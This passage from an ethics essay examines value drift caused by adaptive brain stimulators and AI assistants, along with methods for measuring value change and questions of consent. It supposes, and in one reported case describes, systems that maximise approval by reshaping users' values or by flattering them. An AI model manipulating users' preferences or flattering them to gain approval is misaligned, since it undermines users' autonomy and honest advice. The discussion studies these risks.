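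Third, she would have fewer moments without the system. A chatbot user can put down her phone and talk to a friend, but a patient who switches off her stimulator may get her symptoms back. In the feedback calculation, fewer breaks would mean more rounds of influence and less pull from outside.

The approval example also changes if an implant's software adjusts stimulation to raise a brain signal linked to satisfaction. Suppose one period of stimulation changes what satisfies the user. Reshaping then scores 4 once and 9 nine times, for a total of 85, and becomes worthwhile from the second period instead of the sixth. In the extreme case, the software could raise the signal directly without improving anything in her life.

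A brain stimulator that adjusts itself to the user's satisfaction could gradually change their mood, and with it their values. The adaptive stimulators used for Parkinson's are far from doing this, because they follow a brain rhythm linked to movement symptoms and stay within limits set by a clinician. The risk would be greater in depression, where the symptom is itself a mood, and greater still in a healthy person, who has no symptom to relieve. Values would not shift this way if the software pursued a fixed medical target that satisfaction could not influence, or if long-term changes in mood did not affect values. No one has tested the second possibility.

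### Teachers, books and friends

Outside influences have always shaped people's values. Kanwal and Tran note that parents, schools and health services shape preferences on purpose, and that Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. A person whom no book or friend could change would be worse off. So it is reasonable to ask why influence from software should be more worrying.

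The objection is stronger than it first appears, because a good violin teacher could produce exactly the same numbers as in the history reader's case. Her pupil grumbles through three months of practice, then loves the next seven, although by his original values, which were mostly about football, those months are worth only 2 each. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case. With a different story and the same mathematics, the influence can look desirable. The score of 26 therefore doesn't show that anyone has harmed the history reader. The difference between his case and the pupil's has to come from how their values changed.

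It matters what determines the direction in which values change. A violin teacher might encourage her pupils to love music because she thinks music is worth loving. A system that maximises approval favours whichever values are easiest to satisfy, which may not be better values. A human teacher might have the same effect if her salary depended on her pupils' ratings, because she might teach them to enjoy easy lessons.

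It also matters whether the person can question the influence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that people who rely on doctors or lawyers hand over only part of the decision, can challenge the advice and can hold the adviser accountable, whereas reliance on an AI may lack all three. They slightly overstate the contrast, since friends have no professional duties and a user can ask an assistant for the opposite case. They also acknowledge that AI can show people options they would never have considered. But a user can't easily question an influence she doesn't know about, such as the omission of volunteer work from a list.

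The number of competing influences also matters. A pupil has several teachers, who disagree with one another and with the pupil's parents. A book can be very persuasive, but it doesn't adapt to the reader's mood. An assistant that advises someone on work, marriage and what to read competes with fewer other influences, and millions of other people may be consulting the same one.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI's influence partly by whether a person's wants, goals and values still support one another afterward, and whether she later endorses the outcome. A thorough enough reshaping would pass both tests, because the man who now loves short videos may have no inner conflict and be glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences. That limit could rule out his case, but if it applied to every large change, it would also rule out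 the violin teacher's influence.

A more useful test may be whether the teacher or the assistant would have encouraged the same change if it had made the person harder to please. A good violin teacher trains pupils to hear their own wrong notes, even though this makes them harder to satisfy. An assistant that maximises approval would have no reason to encourage a change like that.

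## How can value drift be measured in an augmented person?

Suppose Marta, the cautious bookkeeper who came to love risk, were a real patient, and her husband told her doctors that she no longer cared about the same things. The doctors would need to find out whether her values had changed, or only her mood, her restraint or the way she answers questionnaires. If her values had changed, they would also need to find out whether the stimulator caused the change and whether she accepts it as her own.

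To answer the first question, the doctors need the same measurements from before and after. For the second, they need some idea of what would have happened without the stimulator, either from similar people who don't have one or from Marta with hers switched off. They can't answer the third without Marta's own considered opinion, preferably from before the change as well as after it, because a device can cause a change that someone has good reason to welcome.

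### Instruments for measuring values

The best-known questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, people taking the revised version read 57 short portraits of a fictitious person of their own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The answers give scores for 19 values, which *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* sorts into four broad groups: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), self-enhancement and conservation. If Marta's score for excitement rose and her score for personal security fell, that would be direct evidence of drift.

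Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all their answers, as *Value incoherence precedes value change* describes. The adjusted scores show what someone cares about more or less than other things, but they hide a general loss of interest. If an apathetic patient rated every item one point lower than before, his adjusted scores would stay the same. Apathy is common in Parkinson's disease, so a study of brain implants should report the unadjusted average too.

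Only three portraits measure each of the 19 values. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the answers scored 0.87 for care for nature but only 0.59 for humility. The four broad groups did better, with 0.81 to 0.90 in the Polish version. People may also read the portraits differently. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* notes that comparisons of average scores between countries may not be meaningful, at least on a shorter version. Comparisons of one person's scores before and after years with an implant could have the same problem.

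A general questionnaire can also miss what matters most to a particular person. Merner and colleagues avoided this by letting patients choose which characteristics to rate. A study of values would also need to ask how important each value is, and could invite people to make a new list each time. But *Critical examination of current response shift methods* points out that people may leave something off a new list because they forgot it, their mood was different or it has improved. A man whose tremor has gone might stop listing his health even though he values it as much as ever.

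Relatives can report what a person does, but they have to guess at the reasons. In the Cleveland study, the trends in patients' and care partners' ratings had correlations of 0.30 to 0.66. Relatives' ratings are therefore useful, but they agree too weakly with the patient's to replace them.

Measuring values through choices with real stakes relies less on what people say about themselves. In one test in the comparison of value models, people repeatedly divide points between themselves and a stranger, and researchers could make the points worth money. But one choice can have many causes. Marta might have invested in the restaurant because she loves risk, because the owner is her friend, or because she decided too fast.

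Diaries could help separate moods from values. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to record what they are doing, how they feel and how much it matters to them. If Marta valued adventure only when she was elated, her mood would be the likelier explanation, but a change in values would be more plausible if she valued it on flat days too. However, frequently asking people what matters to them might lead them to reconsider it, and someone who relies on an AI assistant may let it help with the diary.

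### Separating rules from outcomes

Moral dilemmas are a more indirect measure. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a dilemma in which a driver is about to hit a mother carrying a child and can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. Someone who looks at outcomes will accept swerving because it harms one person instead of two, while someone who thinks it is wrong to harm an innocent person will reject it. In a matched version, a group of children stands where the old woman was, so both ways of thinking lead to rejection. Researchers call the first version incongruent and the second congruent.

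The usual score is the share of incongruent dilemmas in which a person accepts the harm. A high score could mean that she cares a lot about outcomes or that causing harm doesn't bother her much. Conway and Gawronski (2013) separated the two in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* using process dissociation, a method from memory research.

The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability *D*. When neither does, she accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

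- P(reject harm, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *U*, and the second equation then gives *D*:

- *U* = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)
- *D* = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, and her *D* is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86.

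After six months with an AI assistant, she rejects the harm in only 45% of the incongruent dilemmas. The usual score would show only that she has become more willing to accept harm. If she still rejects it in 90% of the congruent dilemmas, her *U* has risen to 0.45 and her *D* has barely changed, at 0.82, so she seems to care more about outcomes. If she now rejects it in only 75% of them, her *U* is still 0.30 but her *D* has dropped to 0.64, so harm seems to bother her less, whatever it achieves.

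Lyu and colleagues used this method to tell which kind of thinking their two chatbots had strengthened, but it is too coarse to diagnose one person. With ten dilemmas of each kind, one changed answer moves a percentage by ten points. If each answer is like an independent draw, the woman's *U* of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.18, and her true figure could easily be close to zero or above 0.6. The formula for *D* also divides by zero when *U* is 1, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five people whose answers were entirely outcome-based. The method therefore can't score people who have fully adopted that view.

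It is also uncertain what the two numbers measure. Ludwig and colleagues note that *D* may reflect a gut aversion to harm or deliberate thought about moral rules. In one of Conway and Gawronski's experiments, people doing a second mental task at the same time scored lower on *U*, though nobody would say the distraction had changed their values. An implant that affected concentration could have the same effect.

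*Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, by Gawronski, Ng and Dale, describes another problem that matters for brain stimulation: in these dilemmas, accepting harm always means acting and rejecting it means doing nothing. Suppose a stimulator made the woman above generally quicker to act, so that she rejected harm ten percentage points less often in both kinds of dilemma. Her *U* would stay at 0.30, but her *D* would fall from 0.86 to 0.71, as if she had lost some respect for moral rules.

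A newer method, the CNI model, adds dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. It separately estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. In two studies using it, mental distraction made people prefer inaction but did not affect their sensitivity to consequences or norms. Because the model can separate these effects, it is the better choice for people with implants. It still relies on imaginary cases, and Gawronski and colleagues say there is mixed evidence on whether answers to traditional dilemmas predict real behaviour.

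### Telling a change from noise

Moral judgments vary even when nobody tries to influence them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings had changed, and 14% had crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66.

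Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. At a third session, only 16% of people said that thinking about or discussing a dilemma had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. People who had changed a rating once were also more likely to change it again. If all of these people had received an implant between the first two sessions, a careless researcher could have attributed a great deal of value drift to it.

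The reliable change index estimates how large a change in one person's score must be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. *suddengains*, which presents software for tracking patients' progress, sets out the calculation. It needs the standard deviation of people's scores and the retest reliability, which is the correlation between scores that the same people give on two occasions. With Merner and colleagues' reliability of 0.828 and an assumed standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, the steps are:

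1. The typical error in one score is 20 × √(1 − 0.828) = 8.3 points.
2. A difference between two scores contains both errors, so its typical error is 8.3 × √2 = 11.7 points.
3. In 95% of cases, noise alone will produce a difference smaller than 1.96 × 11.7 = 23 points.

A patient whose score falls from 70 to 50 may therefore not have changed, while a fall to 45 probably reflects a real change. If the reliability were only 0.66, as for the moral dilemmas, the threshold would be 32 points. Researchers could lower the threshold from 23 points to 11.5 by averaging four scores before the implant and four after it, provided the errors were independent.

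Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, presents the index as a way to judge change person by person instead of by group averages. That suits the study of value drift, where averages can mislead. But McAleavey, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, warns that the index is insufficient or invalid for some purposes. It can also produce too many false positives. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated people who had not changed. In samples of 25 with normally distributed scores, the index flagged 14% to 30% of them as changed, although the target was about 5%. Part of the excess arose because the cut-off applied to both increases and decreases, which would flag about 10% by chance.

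The 23-point threshold depends heavily on the reliability figure used to calculate it. Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues report that earlier simulations produced acceptable false-alarm rates with retest reliability, but not with a common measure of how well a questionnaire's items agree with each other. Retest reliability can still mislead, because people may remember their answers if the tests are close together and may really have changed if they are far apart. Merner and colleagues' figure comes from tests six months apart, so it may understate the reliability and make the threshold too strict.

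Testing many values at once also produces false alarms. With 19 independent scores and a 5% error rate for each, 62% of people who had not changed would show at least one "reliable" change. Researchers should therefore name the few values they expect to move before collecting data, or use the four broad groups.

Even a reliable change may not be caused by the device, because people also change with age, illness and practice at the test. *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia* corrects for practice by subtracting the average change in a comparison group. If a patient's score rose by 25 points and the comparison group's by 10, only 15 points would remain, below the threshold of 23. Pusswald, Wiesbauer and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, quality of life, activities of daily living, and subjective memory*, applied the index to 22 people with deep brain stimulation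 (DBS), alongside 28 people with Parkinson's who had the best available medical treatment and two groups without the disease. They measured mood, quality of life, daily activities and memory complaints. A similar study could measure values.

### When the standard of judgment moves

The standard by which people rate themselves can change. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. They had probably learned to notice their own dogmatism.

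Vanier and colleagues describe three ways this can happen:

- **Recalibration:** the scale changes. A man rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and discovers what severe pain is like. He now rates the same back pain at 3.
- **Reprioritization:** the importance of different things changes. After a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, friendships may count for more in her quality of life than physical ability does.
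- **Reconceptualization:** the meaning of a term changes. After a depression, a person may count exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

Doctors who want to know whether a treatment improved someone's quality of life usually treat all three kinds of response shift as a nuisance. But a study of value drift needs to detect one of them, reprioritization, which Vanier and colleagues define as a change in the respondent's values. A researcher who statistically removed every response shift from the data could remove the drift too.

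The usual remedy for recalibration is the then-test, in which people rate themselves after the treatment and then rate again how they were before it. Suppose a woman rated her patience at 70 before getting an implant. Afterwards, she rates her current patience at 60 and her earlier patience at 45. By her current standard she has gained 15 points, although the original ratings show a loss of 10. The 25-point difference between her two ratings of her earlier patience is the estimate of recalibration.

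Asking an augmented person to rate her former self works only if she remembers accurately what she was like. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested that assumption by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy. In 102 of 162 retrospective answers about their condition before treatment, patients thought about a different period from the one they had originally considered, described their condition differently, or both. One 78-year-old man, asked to recall the week before his treatment, described his life before the cancer diagnosis and said he hadn't been sick at the time.

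The then-test also assumes that people apply the same standard to both ratings they make after treatment, because the ratings are minutes apart. But patients changed their standard of comparison 83 times between those two ratings, and 70 times between the original rating and the post-treatment rating of their current state. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* concludes that no valid method yet separates recalibration from faulty memory.

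Memory is likely to be even less reliable for someone who knows she has a brain implant. Vanier and colleagues describe how people often reconstruct their past by starting from the present and applying a theory about how much they have changed. If Marta believes the stimulator freed her, she may remember herself as more timid than she was. The then-test also relies on Marta to describe her original self after she has changed. It can show how she now sees her past, but it can't replace a record she made at the time.

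A person's overall verdict can also conflict with her scores. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease* followed patients for 11 years, and the one whose quality-of-life score had worsened most was highly satisfied with having had stimulation early. He thought it had slowed his disease. His score and verdict don't show whether he had come to value different things or was comparing his life with the worse one he imagined without the implant.

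### A study that could separate the causes

No single instrument is good enough, but a study could combine them so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses. It might go like this:

1. Over two months, before anyone receives the device or assistant, each participant completes four rounds of tests. These include Schwartz's questionnaire, a personal list of what matters most, paid choices and a few days of diary entries.
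2. Each participant also records which changes in herself she would welcome, tolerate or refuse. For example, she might welcome becoming bolder but refuse to care less about her daughter.
3. The researchers randomly choose half of the participants to start now and half to wait.
4. They repeat the tests every six months for two years. Relatives and trained interviewers also rate each participant, and the interviewers don't know who has the device.
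5. Participants spend some periods with the system off, in random order.
6. At the end, each participant describes how she has changed, reads her original record and says whether she accepts the changes.

The repeated baselines would greatly reduce the number of participants the study needs. If researchers tested people only at the end, they would need about 175 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If scores correlate at 0.66 from one test to the next, adjusting for one baseline lowers that to about 98, and adjusting for the average of four baselines lowers it to about 72. Researchers could easily recruit that many users of AI assistants, but too few people have speech implants yet for a study of that size.

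A two-year wait would be hard to justify for a patient who needs an implant. One alternative is to give everyone the implant and compare two ways of running it. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Wong, Mayberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient with Parkinson's who used adaptive and continuous stimulation at home for four weeks each, in week-long blocks arranged in random order. Neither he nor the researchers assessing him knew which was running. Both settings treat the symptoms, so this design largely avoids comparing a well patient with an ill one. It would show what the adaptive software adds, but not what stimulation does in general, and a week is probably too short for values to change.

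Periods with the system off would help show whether stimulation is sustaining a change in values, but not whether it started the change. If Marta's love of risk faded within days of switching off, the current was probably sustaining it by affecting her mood or restraint. If it remained, the stimulator could still have caused it, since values may outlast the mood that led to them. Only the comparison group could show whether she would have changed anyway.

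| What the researchers find | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores rise and fall as the system goes on and off | A temporary effect on mood, restraint or attention |
| The group with the system changes more than the group without it, and the difference remains when it is off | A lasting change that the system started |
| Both groups change by the same amount | Age, illness, events or practice at the tests |
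| Self-ratings change, but choices and outside ratings do not | A new standard of judgment, or a change that has not yet affected behaviour |

The record from before the change would help researchers assess endorsement, especially in cases like Marta's, where the earlier and later selves disagree. Without it, they would have to ask Marta afterward what she would have said before the change, which amounts to a then-test. But the record would have gaps, because people can't list every change that might happen to them, and someone who has never loved risk may not know what she is refusing.

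Suppose the study goes as well as it could. Marta's scores have changed by far more than noise would explain, the comparison group's scores have stayed the same, and she had written in her record that she would refuse to become a lover of risk. She reads it and replies that a frightened woman wrote it. The researchers now know that her values changed and that the stimulator very probably caused it. They also know that she approves of the change, but the standpoint she judges it from may be part of what changed.

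Researchers could look for support for the change in values that stayed the same, such as Marta's love for her daughter. But her score on a value can stay the same while its meaning to her changes. She might once have thought that loving her daughter meant saving for college, and now think it means teaching her to take chances. If the researchers find nothing from before the change that supports it, they can describe in detail how the earlier and later Marta disagree, but they have no instrument for determining which of them should decide.

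## Can a person consent to a change in their own values?

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had to choose between thinking clearly and being able to move. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden.

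No intermediate stimulation setting worked for the patient. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) reports that the range of workable settings had shrunk as his disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but reasonably mobile.

His doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they let him decide in that state. He chose stimulation and the ward, although this meant giving up his judgement, and they had him legally committed as he wished. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, report that he wanted relief from his parkinsonism.

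### Who should decide?

It makes more sense to ask patients in whichever state they are competent than to always ask them with stimulation off. Asking with it off gives the answer the doctors followed here, but it works only because this man could think clearly in that state. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. Without it she has seizures and struggles to weigh a complex decision, so her doctors should ask her with the device on.

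If the patient's present self decides, whoever sets the stimulator before the conversation can determine the answer. The Dutch patient could choose the ward while unstimulated, but he could not make a valid choice once stimulated.

The third rule requires both selves to agree. If the manic man also wanted the stimulation, he would still end up in the ward under this rule. But if he had begged his doctors to turn it off, they would have had no neutral setting to leave him in while his two selves disagreed.

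His case is easier than some because he was competent in only one state. Meier and D'Sa's other invented patient, Ruth, is competent in both. She has Parkinson's and bowel cancer, and her stimulator lowers her mood. When it is on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer. When it is off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. The table compares these two patients with Marta the bookkeeper, assuming that her love of risk fades when the current is off.

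| | The Dutch patient | Ruth | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The unstimulated self decides** | Stimulation and the ward | The harder operation | She rejects the new settings |
| **The present self decides** | The ward if doctors ask with the current off, no valid answer with it on | Whichever operation she prefers at that moment | She keeps the new settings |
| **Both must agree** | The ward, if the manic man also wants it | Neither, until surgeons find a plan she accepts in both states | No answer |

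Meier and D'Sa want doctors to offer patients like Ruth a chance to decide twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If her answers differ, the doctors could follow the one she gives in her usual state, the latest or the earliest. They could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state, or change the treatment options until she makes the same choice both times. Meier and D'Sa don't recommend any one strategy, because that would require a theory of the authentic self.

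For Ruth, the best of these seems to be showing her her own reasons, since she may recognise that low mood made the harder operation look unbearable. This would probably work less well for Marta, who would find her cautious reasons timid with the current on and her bold ones reckless with it off. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge that the patient has no neutral state from which to compare the two.

### What informed consent requires

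*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) sets out three widely accepted conditions for informed consent. Doctors must give the patient the relevant information in a form she can follow, she must be competent to decide, and nobody may coerce or manipulate her. The paper's definition of competence, taken from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, includes the ability to judge the information in light of one's own values.

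Informed consent works well for a hip replacement, which leaves a patient's values much as they were. But if a treatment might change her values, she can judge it only by her current ones, and she may later judge the result by different ones. As L. A. Paul's vampire example suggests, she may also be unable to imagine what the new values would be like. Her doctors can't tell her how likely such a change is, because no study has measured how often brain implants change values.

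Illness can further complicate consent. According to *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, almost a quarter of people with Parkinson's have mild cognitive impairment at diagnosis. Depression seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. Beeker and colleagues cite research that found impaired understanding in only 5.4% of depressed inpatients and impaired reasoning in 7.6%. More commonly, patients overestimate how much an experimental treatment will help them, but those without a psychiatric illness do this about as much.

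Some ethicists would also require the choice to be authentic. Beeker and colleagues object that doctors could apply this test only after hearing the decision, and would tend to fail patients whose choices they disliked. Many people would dislike the Dutch patient's choice, but he has been bedridden and may know better than they do what that is like.

Beeker and colleagues do make an exception for a depressed woman of 49 who agreed to electroconvulsive therapy because doctors had told her that about one patient in 3,000 dies from it, and she hoped to be the one. They consider her incompetent because consent exists to protect people from harm and she was using it to be harmed. This partly restores the test they reject, since it judges a decision by its motive, but only in an extreme case.

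Consent to a risk also leaves open what should be done if the harm occurs. If a patient accepts a 1% risk of infection and becomes infected, her surgeon hasn't wronged her, but she hasn't agreed to live with an untreated infection. Similarly, even if Marta had accepted a risk that stimulation would alter her values, her doctors would still need to ask what she wanted done about the change, and the person answering would be the altered Marta.

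This is harder to avoid with a stimulator than with a pill. As Pugh and colleagues point out, most drugs wear off between doses, so patients regularly decide whether to continue while the effect is weak or absent. Stimulation is often continuous, so a patient stays on it unless someone actively reduces or stops it, and she is usually under its influence when she considers stopping.

### When patients' goals shift

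People's reasons for having the treatment can also change once it begins. In *Patients' shifting goals for deep brain stimulation and informed consent*, Kubu, Frazier and colleagues (2018) asked whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes how important patients consider their own goals. They recruited 52 people with Parkinson's from a consecutive series. Each named symptom and behavioural goals before surgery, and, as the title indicates, the goals shifted.

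*Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* summarises related work by the same group, which assessed patients before surgery and three and six months after it. On the whole, treatment improved their symptoms and their personal goals. But patients often hoped for relief from non-motor symptoms, which typically respond poorly to DBS, even though several members of the clinical team had discussed expectations with them. Their underlying motives mostly concerned larger parts of life, such as relationships.

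A change in a patient's goals can change whether he thinks a treatment was worth it, even if his values stay the same. Suppose a man gives his tremor 70% of the weight and his friendships 30%, and the treatment improves his tremor by 8 points but damages his friendships by 4. He gains 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4 points. If the weights later reverse, the same result is a loss of 0.4 points, so he may regret the treatment even though his consent was valid.

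This suggests asking patients about their goals more than once before surgery, and asking what they would want if the first goal were met. The second question might reveal that a woman who talks only about her tremor mainly wants to go back to her choir.

### Binding a later self

If the later self can't be trusted to judge the change, the earlier self might try to settle the matter in advance. In an advance directive, a competent person says how doctors should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide. A Ulysses contract goes further by asking others to overrule her later objections. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder sign similar documents asking for hospital treatment when mania begins, even if they refuse it at the time. Dutch law has allowed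 these documents since 2008.

The Dutch patient's choice was similar, since he agreed while clear-minded to be committed to hospital, which he might resist when manic. But most people with bipolar disorder who sign such a contract want to regain their judgement, whereas he arranged to live without sound judgement.

The main objection is that these documents let an earlier self rule a later one. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a directive should govern the care of a woman with dementia even if she now seems content and would be better off without it, because she wrote it when she could still judge her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that the woman now has interests of her own, and may no longer care about the ones the directive protects.

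Dworkin's argument doesn't extend easily to Marta, because she can still judge her life as a whole, though she now judges it differently. Her later decision would also prevail legally. Meier and D'Sa note that in England and Wales, an earlier decision can't bind a patient who has capacity, and that giving it priority would require a new legal mechanism. An advance directive can therefore apply to someone who becomes incompetent, like the Dutch patient under stimulation, but not to someone whose values change while she remains competent.

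There is also a moral reason for the difference. People usually defend Ulysses contracts by saying that the person will be grateful afterwards. That is plausible because Ulysses sails past the island and most manic episodes end. But a change in values may be permanent. Like Parfit's nobleman, who made his wife promise to ignore his older self, Marta would be binding a later self who might never come to agree with her.

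A weaker contract avoids much of this problem by binding her to a procedure and leaving the outcome open. Before surgery, Marta could write that if she ever seems to have become reckless, she wants to spend two weeks on her old settings and reread her reasons before deciding whether to return to the new ones. If she still prefers them, she keeps them. Her doctors couldn't force her to do this, but a request in her own handwriting might persuade her. She could protect her savings more firmly by putting them in an account that also requires her husband's signature.

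Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, proposes a related but non-binding exercise. Before the operation, the patient and a caregiver each describe the patient's personality and identity as they see them. If the caregiver later notices a change, the patient can use these descriptions in deciding about her care. This respects the later self, although the change that worried the caregiver may also lead the patient to dismiss the descriptions.

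### Asking again

Repeated consent instead lets the person decide again as she changes. DBS allows this because most of its effects depend on a current that doctors can adjust or stop. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors may need to tell patients at least twice that DBS could influence their decisions, before the implant and again before any later procedure.

Frequent reviews can still miss a slow change. Suppose Marta's appetite for risk starts at 2 on a ten-point scale and rises by half a point a month. At each monthly review, she accepts any level within one point of her level at the last review. She approves every time and reaches 8 after a year, although she would originally have refused anything above 3. If the clinic compared each review with her original record, it would notice the change in the third month, when she reached 3.5. The reviews therefore need a fixed baseline, even if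 she remains free to reject it.

A trial period has a different advantage, which is that it lets people experience something they could not imagine. Trials are more useful for some kinds of augmentation than others. Trying an AI assistant requires almost no commitment, but a trial of deep brain stimulation (DBS) starts after the patient has already had brain surgery. And people who try a device that changes values will judge the trial partly by the values it gave them. Ending every trial with a period off the device, and letting the person decide only then, would help. Meier and D'Sa estimate that most effects of DBS wear off within a few hours, though a change in values might persist. The off period can also cause psychiatric patients extreme distress or put them in danger.

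The right to change one's mind may also weaken over time. Meier and D'Sa warn that initially reversible effects might become permanent after years of stimulation, though nobody knows how long this would take. If so, a patient who agrees to "try it and see" should know that turning back may become harder.

### When someone takes the device away

Consent includes the right to stop using an implant, but users may also need a right to keep it. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, took part in the seizure-advisory implant trial and came to think of the device as part of herself. When NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to remortgage their house to buy the device. They failed, and she was the last participant to have the implant removed.

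In *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (2023), Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook reported on interviews with one participant over six years. They describe her lasting distress after her implant was removed, and suggest that the removal may have violated her rights as a person. Ienca has argued that if an implant can become part of someone's self, nobody should remove it without that person's consent except for medical reasons.

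This is one person's account, and the argument doesn't depend on the claim about the self. Losing a device that lets someone bathe without fear of drowning would seriously harm her even if she thought of it as a tool. A right to refuse removal also wouldn't keep the device working. Without a company to supply batteries, software and repairs, Leggett might have been left with a nonworking implant and some risk of infection.

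Leggett's case does show that the earlier self doesn't always deserve priority. People who join a trial normally accept that it will end and that they may lose the device. Leggett made that decision before she knew what the implant would mean to her, and it still bound her once she depended on it. Most readers will sympathise with the later Leggett, and many with the earlier Marta. A rule that always favours the earlier self, or always the later one, will get one of these cases wrong. A relevant difference may be that Leggett's device helped her pursue things she had wanted all along, such as safety and independence.

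Tu lists the loss of functions people depend on among the safety problems reported in studies of implants, and wants the end of use to be planned for from the start. But it remains unsettled who is responsible for the costs. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* lists needs that may arise after a trial, including continued access, maintenance, removal and medical care. It says that researchers, institutions, manufacturers and funders may share the responsibility, but leaves open how they would do so in practice.

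People who have had implants have now made their own proposals. *OUR BCI* (BCI Pioneers Coalition, 10 November 2026) sets out recommendations in 13 areas, which trial participants developed with academic researchers over a year of online discussions. It calls on the field to teach prospective participants how to assess a trial, including its financial protections and plans for what happens afterwards. It also calls on doctors to stop withholding information about trials, since passing it on doesn't amount to a recommendation to join.

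Another recommendation is to put prospective participants in touch with people who have already had an implant. Their advice is probably the best available help with a change that is hard to imagine, but it could have the same flaw as the advice of L. A. Paul's vampires, who all recommend becoming a vampire. It would be more reliable if participants also spoke to people who disliked or lost their implants.

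According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the recommendations also include maintaining devices for a reasonable period after a trial. That would have given Leggett more time, but it wouldn't guarantee a device for life. The coalition's founder, Ian Burkhart, had an implant for seven and a half years, during which he took part in two trials. The coalition wants its proposals to lead to a binding code of practice, because research teams can currently ignore them.

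### Accepting an assistant with a click

Hardly anyone who uses an AI assistant has given informed consent in the medical sense. New users accept terms that few people read, and the company can later change how the assistant behaves without asking them again. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it released a flattering version of ChatGPT. A patient would have good reason to complain if a clinic changed her stimulator settings overnight without telling her.

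Consent as formal as a surgeon's would be excessive for software that someone uses to plan a holiday. Asking about every update would achieve little, because people would soon click through without reading. Asking again would make more sense when an update changes how the assistant gives personal advice, or when it starts remembering past conversations. Even then, telling users about an influence may not protect them. In the experiments with biased writing suggestions, people's opinions shifted just as much when researchers had warned them.

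Companies can also withdraw an assistant that people want to keep. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, some because they felt attached to it, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. The users lost much less than Leggett did, but they had no more say in the original decision than she had in hers.

### Soldiers and employees

Pressure can undermine consent even when a person understands the device perfectly. Leentjens and colleagues say researchers should check that a volunteer for psychiatric DBS isn't joining because a partner or relative wants them to. Soldiers face stronger pressure because they must obey their superiors' orders. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military obtained permission to give troops an investigational treatment against nerve gas without their informed consent.

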